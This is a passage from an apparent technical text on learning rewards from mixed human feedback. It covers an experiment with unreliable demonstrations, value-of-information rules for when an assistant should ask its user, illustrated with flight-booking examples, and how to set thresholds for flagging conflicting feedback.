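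Baur and colleagues argue that joint learning can tolerate an unreliable source of feedback. To test this, they made one kind of feedback much less reliable than the program assumed. The table shows how much of its normal performance the program kept in three grid worlds when it learned from all four kinds of feedback.

| Unreliable feedback | Cliff | Sparse reward | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 90% | 90% | 96% |
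| Ratings | 100% | 100% | 105% |
| Stops | 100% | 90% | 105% |
| Demonstrations | 38% | 50% | 77% |
| All four | 43% | 50% | 56% |

Joint learning worked well with every kind of unreliable feedback except demonstrations. With unreliable demonstrations, the program scored 38 in the cliff world and 50 in the sparse one. In the same worlds, it scored 59 and 80 when it learned from comparisons alone, and 84 and 90 when it learned from stops alone. It would therefore have done better without demonstrations than with demonstrations it treated as more reliable than they were.

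The exact figures are uncertain because each is an average of only ten runs. For demonstrations in the first two worlds, the standard errors are 13 and 17 points. Each run also used 64 comparisons but only one demonstration. Random errors partly cancel out across 64 answers but can't with a single demonstration, which may explain some of the difference. The program assumed a β of 10 for demonstrations when the true value was 0.1, so the experiment tested misjudged noise rather than a systematic conflict.

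These results are still a reason not to trust demonstrations by default. Starting with demonstrations and refining the reward with comparisons, as Bıyık and colleagues do, can be efficient, but it doesn't justify giving demonstrations a high β. If we haven't measured how reliable the demonstrations are, we should assume a low β and check whether the reward learned from them predicts held-out comparisons before relying on it.

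### When to ask the person

A program can also ask the person which source to follow, but questions take time and attention. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a rule for AI assistants that applies here:

ask if (expected value of acting after the answer) − (expected value of acting now) > cost of asking.

We can apply this to Alice by assuming that either her words or her bookings reflect what she wants, and adding the dollar value of the travel time to each ticket price.

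| Flight | Total cost if her words are right | Total cost if her bookings are right |
|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | $82 | $2.00 |
| $2, 5 hours | $47 | $2.56 |
| $6, 2 hours | $24 | $6.22 |
| $9, 1 hour | $18 | $9.11 |

If each source has a 50% chance of being right, the $9 flight has the lowest expected cost, $13.56. If Alice can reliably tell us which source is right, we book the best flight in either case, and the expected cost falls to $10. Her answer therefore saves $3.56 on average, so a question that takes $1 worth of her time is worth asking.

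| Chance that her words are right | Best flight without asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2, 5 hours | $1.98 |
| 50% | $9, 1 hour | $3.56 |
| 90% | $9, 1 hour | $0.71 |

If asking her costs $1, the program should ask even when it is 95% sure that her bookings are right, because wrongly following them costs $64. Wrongly following her words costs only $7.11, so the program shouldn't ask if it is 90% sure that they are right. A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" ignores this difference. In tests with language models, Dong and colleagues' rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

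These figures assume that a dollar is worth the same to Alice whichever source is right. In the 50/50 case, the $1 flight comes out ahead if we instead assume that an hour is worth the same, and the $2 flight comes out ahead if we use the raw weights. The data can't show which of these three approaches is right, so the designer has to choose one and explain why.

Alice's answer might also be wrong, because it is another statement and her statements are one of the two sources in conflict. If her answer identifies the right source only 80% of the time, the value of asking in the 50/50 case drops from $3.56 to $0.56, and a $1 question is no longer worthwhile. A better question would mention both sources: "You said you wanted the shortest flight, but you usually book the cheapest. Which matters more for this trip?" The program could also do the work both sources agree on, such as finding flights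 on the right date, and let Alice choose between them.

Asking matters less if mistakes are easy to fix. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) include later corrections in the value of acting, and their assistant often acts first when corrections are easy. If Alice can cancel for free within a day, the program might book a flight and then tell her why it chose that one.

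How long a learner should look for other evidence before asking a question also depends on the penalty for asking. In an example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the best policy is to ask at once if the penalty is at most 1.5 units, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

### Which conflicts are worth acting on

The right threshold for calling a feature contested depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose we check 20 features, two of which really conflict. A test at the 5% level that detects a real conflict 80% of the time will, on average, find 1.6 of the two and wrongly flag 0.9 of the other 18. At the 1% level, the same test would find 1.2 and wrongly flag 0.2.

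| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed conflict | Expected cost at the 5% level | Expected cost at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $18 | $9.00 | $15.10 |
| $18 | $2 | $17.00 | $4.90 |

If a flag leads only to a couple of extra questions, we can use the looser threshold. If it makes a robot stop work or discard a large dataset, we need the stricter one, or a correction for the number of features tested. Repeating the test as data arrive also makes false alarms more likely. Ten equally spaced tests at the 5% level, each using all the data so far, have about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. We should therefore fix the schedule in advance and use a stricter threshold for each test.

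A real and highly significant conflict may still have no effect on behaviour. With enough data, we could be certain that Alice's words imply a value of $2.00 an hour and her bookings imply $2.50. The program would choose the two-hour flight for $6 at either value, so asking her which is right would only waste her time. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the general principle that a question has no positive value as information if its answer wouldn't change the agent's beliefs, permissions or the value of any action. Here an answer would change the program's beliefs but not its choice.

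Even when a small disagreement changes the choice, it may cost little. If an hour saved is really worth $3.10 to Alice and we use $2.90, we book the two-hour flight instead of the one-hour flight, and she loses only ten cents. The loss on one booking is at most the error in the hourly value times the difference in hours between the two flights.

This bound covers only flights like these, and a reward used for robot control may have to score far more extreme options, as in the feeding task of Tien and colleagues. So before dismissing a conflict as too small to matter, we should optimise each source's reward and score the resulting behaviour with the other reward. If both behaviours score nearly as well as the best available under each reward, the program can act on either reward.
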